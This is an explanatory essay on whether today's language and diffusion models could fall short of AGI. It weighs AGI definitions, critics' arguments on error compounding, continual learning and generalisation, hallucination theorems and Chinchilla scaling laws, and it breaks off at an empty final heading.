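# Could today's language and diffusion models fail to lead to AGI, and how should forecasters weigh that?

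## What falling short of AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do essentially all the cognitive work people can. Companies that hope to build it rely mostly on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text and then, through further training, learn to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, video or text, are the other family behind the boom in generative AI. Both kinds have improved quickly as developers gave them more data, computing power and training, but researchers disagree about whether that improvement will lead to AGI. In 2026, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80%, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators".

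The two men disagree partly about facts and partly about what words mean. People who say that LLMs will fall short of AGI may use both "LLM" and "AGI" to mean very different systems, and "fall short" can describe at least four different futures.

### How the two kinds of model work

A neural network is a large collection of numerical weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, as the AI newsletter Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and training adjusts them. Most LLMs use a 2017 design, also called the transformer, in which the network can draw on all the preceding text when it processes each word, up to a limit called the context window.

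The first and best-known stage is pretraining. The developer splits a huge amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives 0. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

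A pretrained network only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good replies, and then on human judgments of which of two replies is better.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model gets, for example, a maths problem with a known result or a software project with a missing feature and a set of tests. It makes many attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the kind of steps that led to a pass more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says the laboratories are betting that millions of such tasks, spread over thousands of practice environments, will produce a general skill at solving problems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI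 to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, write that the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and more.

Once the model is in use, it can write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, which uses extra computing power for each answer (inference compute). Software around it can run its code, fetch documents and put the results back into the context window. The weights stay fixed throughout, so a user who praises a reply doesn't change the model.

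Developers train a diffusion model on a different exercise. They take an image from the training set and mix it with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a runs from almost 1, where the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0, where it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and usually a caption, and it estimates the noise that was added. Its loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, guided by the caption, removes part of it, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. Text has no brightness values to add noise to, so diffusion models for text commonly hide words instead and learn to fill them in.

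An ordinary LLM fixes its output one token at a time, whereas a diffusion model works on the whole output at every step. An image generator alone would meet none of the definitions of AGI below. Diffusion matters here mainly as a possible component of AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention diffusion-based decision-making as a technique for planning ahead, in which the network removes noise from a sequence of actions instead of a picture.

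### Three definitions of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human cognition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, bases its definition on jobs. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses four demonstrations, and Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same four.

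| Definition | What the system must do | Physical skill | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, for a score of 100% | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | None | Five times the cost of the human labour |
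| Metaculus criteria, from Manifold | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges; score 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a broad question set; solve 90% of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Assemble a 1:8 scale model car | None |

A system could be AGI by one definition and not by another. Suppose it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at every desk job, at twice the cost of employing that person, but cannot guide a robot arm. It is AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it fails the Metaculus criteria because it cannot assemble the required model car. Another system might meet the Metaculus criteria by holding up in a two-hour conversation, acing the exams and building the car, yet fall short of the Institute's definition because it is very bad at running a lawsuit for eight months.

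Because the institute's definition includes a cost limit, a system could come to meet it without becoming more capable. A system that could do all the work in the definition at ten times the human price would fail. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same system would pass a year later, at two and a half times the human price.

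A very able system can also fall short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' score. GPT-5 (2025) got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. A model that got full marks on everything except storing new long-term memories would score 90%.

Other definitions of AGI set a much lower bar. Genewein and colleagues use the term for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that AGI already exists, by which he means an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Metaculus has also changed how it uses the term. Its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* originally set an easier test, with a school mathematics exam and an Atari game in place of the model car, and the site now calls the system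 in that question "weakly general". A quoted "Metaculus date for AGI" could therefore come from either question.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of AGI definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under psychometric definitions or those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may be out of date. The disagreement between them is still useful because all the definitions were applied to the same evidence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept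 with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors go further. They argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, and would drop the term AGI and focus on how fast a system learns new tasks.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also separates the two, and asks its panel to rate AI's impact on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. AGI could conceivably arrive without transforming the world, if institutions adopt it as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies. AI that falls short of AGI could also be transformative. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell fourfold each year, a workload that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost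 just under a thousand dollars in ten years. At that price, today's AI could reorganise a good deal of office work even if no model became more capable.

### Four outcomes

A capability plateau occurs when ability stops rising, or nearly stops, while inputs keep growing. For example, a developer might train a model in 2029 with a hundred times the computing power of its 2027 predecessor, and with good data to match, but find that it succeeds and fails at much the same tasks. A plateau could come below or above the level of AGI, and only a plateau below it would be a shortfall. Genewein and colleagues think the present paradigm might reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, and say that the timing and level of any plateau will remain hard to predict.

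An input limit produces a similar curve for a different reason. Genewein and colleagues break the recent growth in effective computing power into three yearly factors: 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from rising investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms. Together they multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, or roughly 1,400 over three years. If investors stopped increasing their spending, growth would fall to a factor of 4.5 a year, or about 90 over three years. The true figure might be lower, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Each additional unit of effective computing power would still add as much ability as before, but far fewer units would be added. Progress would pick up again if spending started rising again. Data and electricity can run short in the same way.

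If progress is uneven, models will keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answers quickly, and lag at tasks that depend on judgment or slow feedback. Patel gives the example of using ordinary websites, which models have learned more slowly than coding even though a program can easily check whether an order went through. He suspects the trouble is repetition, because a developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon won't let a thousand bots practise on its checkout page. Winning court cases or building a business is even harder to practise, since one attempt takes months or years and can't be rerun. The result might be a system that can prove new theorems but can't be trusted to run a small restaurant.

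An average over many tests would hide uneven progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes plotting each system against a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, which would show when a system is near the top on nine and below the human median on the tenth. If progress is uneven, most benchmark charts keep rising while a definition of AGI that requires a system to do every occupation remains unmet.

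The last outcome is that AGI arrives through a successor approach, a new discovery as important as the transformer. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, lists candidates that researchers who left the big laboratories are now working on. They include world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, and neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules. For example, LLMs might level off in 2028, a laboratory might then train a world model on its existing chips, and AGI might arrive in 2032. In that case, a forecaster who had said that LLMs would never reach AGI would have been right, but badly wrong to infer that AGI was generations away.

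Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a limit on LLMs is not necessarily a limit on AI. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off from LLMs. LeCun would place the branch roughly at the transformer and keep deep learning, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander argues that neither branch point implies a long delay, because the chips already exist and laboratories would switch quickly to a new method once the old one stalled. His timing rests on a rule of thumb about the gaps between past discoveries, which is thin evidence, but the distinction between a limit on LLMs and a limit on AI doesn't depend on it.

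### What counts as the current approach

In early 2022, an LLM was mostly a text predictor. A 2026 agent may keep notes between sessions, run code, reason for hours, and have used more training compute for reinforcement learning than for general pretraining. Someone who predicted in 2022 that LLMs would not reach AGI can say that such an agent isn't what they meant by an LLM, while someone who predicted that they would can still count it as one, with all its additions.

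Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They describe the current recipe as pretraining and several rounds of tuning, after which the weights are fixed and the model uses reasoning and tools. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this will not suffice for human-level AGI, but they cite no survey. They expect laboratories to add what is missing, such as much longer context and learning after release, and they count those additions as evolutions. Completely new architectures or training procedures would be shifts. The boundary is blurry even in their own account, since they give explicit world models as an example of a shift and, a paragraph later, include robust internal world models in the evolution.

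The current approach means today's kind of neural networks, pretrained on large datasets and improved by reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, without another discovery as large as the transformer. How much a developer can reuse is a fair guide to the size of a change. A new system is still within the current approach if a team can build it from an existing pretrained LLM with more training and added software, but probably not if the team has to train something else by another method.

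An LLM could keep learning after release without any change to its weights, by filling an ever longer context window with its experience of the job, perhaps six months' worth. That would plainly still be the current approach. Alternatively, the developer could keep updating the weights from use. The obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes some existing remedies, such as mixing in old data or restricting changes to the important weights. If those are enough, the system would still be a descendant of today's models.

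The hard case is something like Hope, a Google prototype that the IBM article also covers. Some of its parts update quickly to handle the immediate context, and others update slowly to capture stable patterns. Google reported that it beat a standard transformer on language modelling and common-sense reasoning, though an IBM engineer quoted in the article said the results do not solve forgetting. A team would have to pretrain such a network from scratch, but would still train it to predict text. If a scaled-up Hope led to AGI, a sceptic could say that the transformer had failed, and an optimist could say that language models had succeeded. Under the reuse test, Hope looks more like a "successor", but the classification would have to depend on the size of the discovery, and people may only agree on that afterwards.

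An LLM joined to a separate planner is the other awkward case. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) keeps the LLM as a store of patterns and adds a layer that decides where to look, what counts as evidence and when to stop. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single scaled-up model will not be enough, and that a system that splits a task among specialised agents learns from far fewer examples. Their derivation relies on two strong assumptions, that tasks separate cleanly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. Both papers read as arguments against scaling alone, but the systems they describe can be built from existing parts. Liao and colleagues name the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code as early examples. A planner made of software and further calls to an LLM belongs to the current approach.

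A system could instead rely on a planner that learned its own model of the physical world from video and robot experience, with the LLM only translating instructions into goals. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a small step in this direction by LeCun and colleagues, a world model that adjusts during planning when, for instance, an object weighs less than predicted. If most of the system's ability came from such a planner, crediting the result to LLMs would be hard to justify. The system might not even count as AGI on Metaculus, whose criteria require one "unified" system and exclude a set of specialised subsystems "cobbled together" for the tests.

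## Arguments that the models lack something essential

People who expect LLMs to fall short of AGI usually name an ability that the models lack. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a typical list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Developers have closed several gaps in the models' abilities since 2022, so critics also have to explain why more training, longer reasoning or added software could not close the gap they name, and some explain this much better than others.

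### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument fits on one slide. In a March 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that every token an LLM produces has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He concluded that such models are "doomed", and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. LeCun had shown the same slide that January, along with the complaint that LLMs have no common sense and can't plan their answers.

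If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, independent of the other steps, it gets through 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and through 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they answer, so if this calculation applied to them, they would almost never get anything right.

As *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out, the algebra is correct, but it applies only if errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The rows below show how much the result depends on that assumption. Each has an average error rate of 0.001 per step.

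| What happens to errors | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are independent, and the model never corrects them | 37% | 0.005% |
| They all fall on one task in ten, at ten times the rate | 90% | 90% |
| After an error, each step has a 1% chance of putting the work right | 91% | 91% |
| A reliable checker tests each block of 1,000 steps and allows up to ten attempts | 99% | 90% |

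Allowing retries adds less work than one might expect, since a block that succeeds 37% of the time needs 2.7 attempts on average. But retrying requires a way to check each attempt, which is easy to provide for software and hard for legal strategy.

A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a reasoning model can write down a wrong answer, detect the mistake and revise it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. The formula still fits mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong account, and mistakes that the model never detects. It can't show how often a model recovers from its mistakes, so that has to be measured.

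LeCun's other argument compares a model's training text with what a small child sees. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức gives his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, they have sent it about 100 terabytes. So a child has taken in at least as much data as the largest models, nearly all of it about the physical world. LeCun infers that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence.

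But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of vision is nearly identical to the next, and ordinary video compression discards most of the data. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 100 terabytes, yet they grow up to reason, study and work like anyone else. LeCun could reply that they learn by touching and moving things, which is plausible, but then his argument depends on interaction rather than the amount of visual data. Developers can also train models on video, and experiments will have to show how much physics the models learn from it.

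LeCun's figures on text may support a different criticism, that models learn inefficiently. In the interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through a model's training text. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount.

LeCun has not changed his mind about LLMs, and in 2026 he was still working on world models, the alternative he favours. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he credited LLMs with superhuman knowledge in text form but denied that they understand physical reality. His opponent, the physicist Adam Brown, replied that simple objectives can produce complex abilities at sufficient scale, as evolution did, and that models now solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Brown's evidence is about mathematics, so it doesn't answer LeCun's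 point about the physical world. Whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI, since Metaculus's criteria include a physical task and the Forecasting Research Institute's do not.

### Skill, goals and experience

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test abstract reasoning, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He argues that skill alone doesn't prove intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data. AGI would have to cope with tasks that nobody had prepared it for. Since LLMs owe their skill to enormous amounts of data, their high scores are weak evidence of how close they are to AGI.

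Suppose one player learns a new card game in ten hands and another needs ten million. By Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, even if they end up playing equally well. An employer might not care about the difference when many people do the task and a laboratory can simulate it. If ten million practice hands cost the laboratory $10,000 and a million copies of the model then use the skill, the inefficiency costs one cent per copy. This reasoning fails for problems that come up only once, which make up much of a senior manager's or a scientist's work.

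Chollet has changed his view more than most of the critics. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on his ARC puzzles in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not, and in a 2025 conversation with Patel he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. LLMs have since scored well on some of the later ARC puzzles. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but Chollet said that in mid-2024, before o3, so it is a poor guide to his current view.

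Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the way LLMs learn. He told Patel in September 2025 that an intelligent agent has goals, acts on the world and learns from what happens next. Pretraining teaches a model what a person would write next, but doesn't define which outcomes in the world are better. In his view, a system without a goal has no standard for telling good actions from bad ones, so it can't learn from its own work. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes how general methods that used more computing power repeatedly overtook hand-built human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake LLMs in the same way.

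This is a fair description of pretraining, but developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model has the goal of passing tests and is rewarded according to a checker's results. Imitation also makes that stage practical. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is sceptical about LLMs, illustrates this with partly invented numbers in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). An untrained network might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, and all the later training to 30%. At 10⁻⁵⁰, reinforcement learning alone would almost never find a success to reward, whereas at 0.1% it finds one in every thousand attempts on average. Sutton is still right that the learning stops when the developer stops training.

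### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. LLMs mostly lack this ability because their weights stay fixed during use.

Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that laboratories pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Human workers don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

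There are possibilities between these two. A laboratory might build practice environments because they earn money now, or because they help produce an automated researcher that works out how to make models learn. A model that has already rehearsed ten thousand skills also has less to learn in any particular workplace. And Patel's conclusion is about timing. He describes learning on the job as the next big breakthrough, which suggests he thinks it is achievable.

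Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in October 2025, when he told Patel that AI agents could not remember what they were told and would take a decade to work properly. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had plainly changed his mind about coding agents, but not necessarily about AGI, since an agent can be excellent at programming and still be unable to remember what it was told.

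Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that the gap will persist. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. A longer context window or better notes can help a model keep track of information. Building knowledge is what AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does over a million games against itself, or what a person does over twenty years in a career. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

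Byrnes imagines a developer who trains a transformer to imitate another network while that network learns an Atari game over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. To go on imitating, the transformer would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the other network achieves by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, because the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that does so is no longer imitating.

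Byrnes also proposes training an LLM on data with everything related to linear algebra removed, putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and asking it to solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. He predicts that it will fail. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks this chain is too long for one pass. The model can write notes to itself, but it would read them on the next pass with the same weights, so they would be as unintelligible as the textbook was.

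A commenter on the post replies that a model can get around this limit by writing. Each new token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so a model can work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and start the next stage from there. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the model's internal state at each position is thousands of numbers. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at using writing this way, but thinks that automating AI research may not require inventing a new field like linear algebra, because AI research already has most of its concepts and plenty of easy improvements left.

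Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra test, so for now his forecast rests on his reading of the architecture. Even if he is right, his argument covers only models with frozen weights. He leaves open whether a developer could make an LLM learn continually by collecting its experience and retraining it in a loop, which could still count as part of the current approach. He also warns readers not to take the post as proof that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

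### Generalisation and reliability

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but today's models resemble a more extreme version of the first. Sutskever notes that evolution can't have prepared people for programming, though it may explain why they learn to see and walk so quickly. He infers that the brain uses some better principle of learning, and that scaling current methods further will not supply it.

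Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, made a stronger version of this argument in *A Bear Case* (2025). He pictured a model's abilities as small, separate regions in the space of problems, so a model can excel at one task and fail badly at another that any person would find just as easy.

The usual reply is that enough practice environments will either cover the full range of tasks or, as the laboratories are betting, teach the model to generalise. Experiments on unfamiliar problems give direct evidence on whether models generalise. Sutskever's comparison is about how much practice a model needs, so it supports the view that the route to AGI is slow or expensive at least as well as the view that there is a limit to what these models can achieve. He expected a system that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years, after more research.

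Marcus has made a related argument for over two decades. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a neural network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When the network received an odd number, which ends in 1, it got the last digit wrong. People infer that the rule is to copy any input, but the network had learned only the pattern for each digit in its training examples. Marcus concludes that reliable reasoning needs symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that hold for every value of those variables. Without them, he thinks, neural networks will keep failing unpredictably outside their training data.

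LLMs can now write and run a one-line program that copies any number. Marcus regards this as a concession, because the interpreter that runs the program is a symbolic system. He has a point, but his argument is then against neural networks on their own, which few laboratories still rely on for such work. An LLM that calls a code interpreter is within the current approach. The remaining objection is that the network still has to choose which program to write, and can choose badly. Marcus's 2026 description of LLMs as "deeply flawed imitators" suggests that his view has barely changed.

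### What the hallucination theorems prove

Some critics treat unreliability as a mathematical certainty. They cite two papers on hallucination, the habit LLMs have of stating falsehoods with confidence.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats the truth as a function that assigns the correct answer to every question, and defines hallucination as giving any other answer. The paper lists all possible LLMs as M1, M2, M3 and so on, and numbers all possible questions. It then constructs a truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from M1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from both M1's and M2's answers, and so on. M5 is therefore wrong about question 5 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from the question with its own number onward. So for any such list, there is some truth on which every model hallucinates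 infinitely often.

The proof is valid, but it assumes nothing about LLMs except that a computer can run them. It therefore applies equally to LeCun's world models, to the symbolic systems that Marcus favours, and to people, if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. A limit that every computable system shares can't distinguish LLMs from AGI. The proof also defines the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong, and there is no reason to think that the correct answers to medical or legal questions follow that pattern.

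Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove something closer to practice. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model either saw them in training or has to guess. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By an old statistical result, that share also estimates how often a question will concern a birthday that the data left out. Apart from small correction terms, the paper shows that

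error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once

so this model would get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training data well, and which therefore answers where it ought to say that it doesn't know.

The paper also says that hallucination is avoidable, since a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. LLMs keep guessing after further training partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even at 10% confidence. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence.

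Neither theorem implies that these models can't reach AGI. No definition in use requires a system to be free of error, and the Forecasting Research Institute's requires it to outperform the 90th-percentile professional. Such a professional doesn't know many strangers' birthdays either, but can look them up.

### Dangerous AGI from another source

Byrnes and Ruthenis think it is a mistake to take doubts about LLMs as reassurance about AI, as people often do. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes wrote that LLMs would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but that a different kind of AI probably would, in perhaps 5 to 25 years. His evidence is the human brain, a single design that is simple enough to fit in the genome and that learned to farm, do mathematics and build rockets. Byrnes thinks that once someone finds a comparable algorithm, it might need only one gaming graphics card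 to train, and at most about 30 person-years of work to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. He also expects it to be more dangerous, because LLMs get much of their decent behaviour from imitating people, and a system that learned purely from rewards would not.

The brain proves that some algorithm produces general intelligence, but it leaves open whether LLMs could get there by a longer and more expensive route. Byrnes says that the essay doesn't argue against that possibility and that he could be wrong. He also concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely leap ahead through an idea that everyone had missed for years.

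In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI, though he put about 20% on their becoming transformative or catastrophic. His *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* (2025) gave a 5% chance that LLMs were already generally intelligent, 10% that they would become so in a sudden jump, and 5% that they would automate LLM research with dramatic results without ever becoming AGI. The remaining 80% went to disappointing outcomes, and he would have bet against LLMs automating even routine LLM research.

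By autumn 2026 Ruthenis had given up that bet. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he now thinks it clear that the current approach can produce AI that is superhuman at hacking, at the kind of research that improves LLMs, and at "workmanlike" mathematics, and that the effects might rival the industrial revolution. He still doesn't expect it to lead to AI that surpasses people at everything, because LLMs seem to him unable to come up with new concepts. In his view, even OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, combined known pieces by known methods. He finds it telling that a model produced such a big result before it produced even a small new idea.

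Ruthenis raises an obvious objection to his own argument. If a problem can only be solved with a new idea, a model trained on it with enough computing power should eventually find that idea. He replies that this might take more computing power than anyone will ever have, as it would for a program that wrote proofs at random. He may be right, but he offers no estimate and admits that he can't define innovation precisely. He has now conceded much of what LLMs can do while keeping his conclusion, so it is important to ask what would change his mind.

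### Which arguments predict a failure one could observe

Several of the arguments come with a test, or imply one.

| Argument | Failure to look for | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun on compounding error | Success falls exponentially as tasks get longer | Success holds up on much longer tasks because models fix their mistakes |
| Patel and Karpathy on learning on the job | An agent is no better at a job after six months than after a week | It improves with experience, as a new employee does |
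| Byrnes on building knowledge | A model trained without linear algebra can't extend it from textbooks | It solves new problems that depend on the missing concepts |
| Sutskever on generalisation | Models need far more practice than people to learn a new skill | The amount of practice falls towards the human level |
| Marcus on reliability | Models fail when someone lengthens or rewords a problem they can solve | Their accuracy barely changes |

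Each of these failures could persist without keeping LLMs below every definition of AGI, but at least a forecaster can watch for it.

Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't predict any particular failure, because any success might have come from extra training data. His puzzles do yield predictions. Sutton's claim that LLMs have no real goals is compatible with almost any performance, and his forecast that other systems will overtake them can be tested only once a serious rival exists. LeCun's comparison of data volumes doesn't identify a task that a model would fail, and the hallucination theorems don't describe a failure that would distinguish LLMs from AGI.

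Ruthenis's argument about new concepts is harder to test because, as he states it, a sceptic can call any new result "conceptually stale" after the fact. A reply to his post suggests a better criterion, which is how long other experts need to absorb the result. The best work of great mathematicians takes them days or months of study because they have to learn new ways of thinking. The writer of the reply believes that mathematicians with the right background can follow what LLMs have produced so far almost at once. If a model published a proof that specialists needed a month to understand, because of its ideas rather than its length or poor writing, Ruthenis would struggle to call it stale.

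## Scaling laws and the inputs to scaling

Even if LLMs lack something that people have, developers might get a long way by building bigger ones. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as model size, data and computing power grow. Developers can use it to estimate roughly how much more of these inputs they need for a given improvement. Whether they can keep scaling depends on how much text, electricity, money and chip supply they can secure.

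### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the average pretraining loss per token, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

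DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For it, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which total about 0.25.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the computing power C is roughly 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can choose a large network and less text, or the reverse. At the best split, both penalties fall as the same power of C:

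reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.15)

Ten times the computing power therefore leaves about 70% of the reducible loss, a hundred times leaves 49%, and a thousand times leaves 35%. For a model like Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase would lower the total loss from 1.94 to about 1.86. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

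Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28, with α almost unchanged at 0.35, and put E at 1.82. The old values implied that a developer with more computing power should increase the amount of training text faster than the size of the network, which contradicted DeepMind's two other methods. The new values agree with those methods that both should grow at about the same rate. DeepMind's error margins were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that tight would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

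With the correction, scaling takes slightly less computing power. Ten times the computing power now leaves 66% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computing power instead of 90. But each further improvement still takes many times more computing power than the last. The law predicts these diminishing returns, so they can't be evidence that it no longer holds.

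### Loss and usefulness

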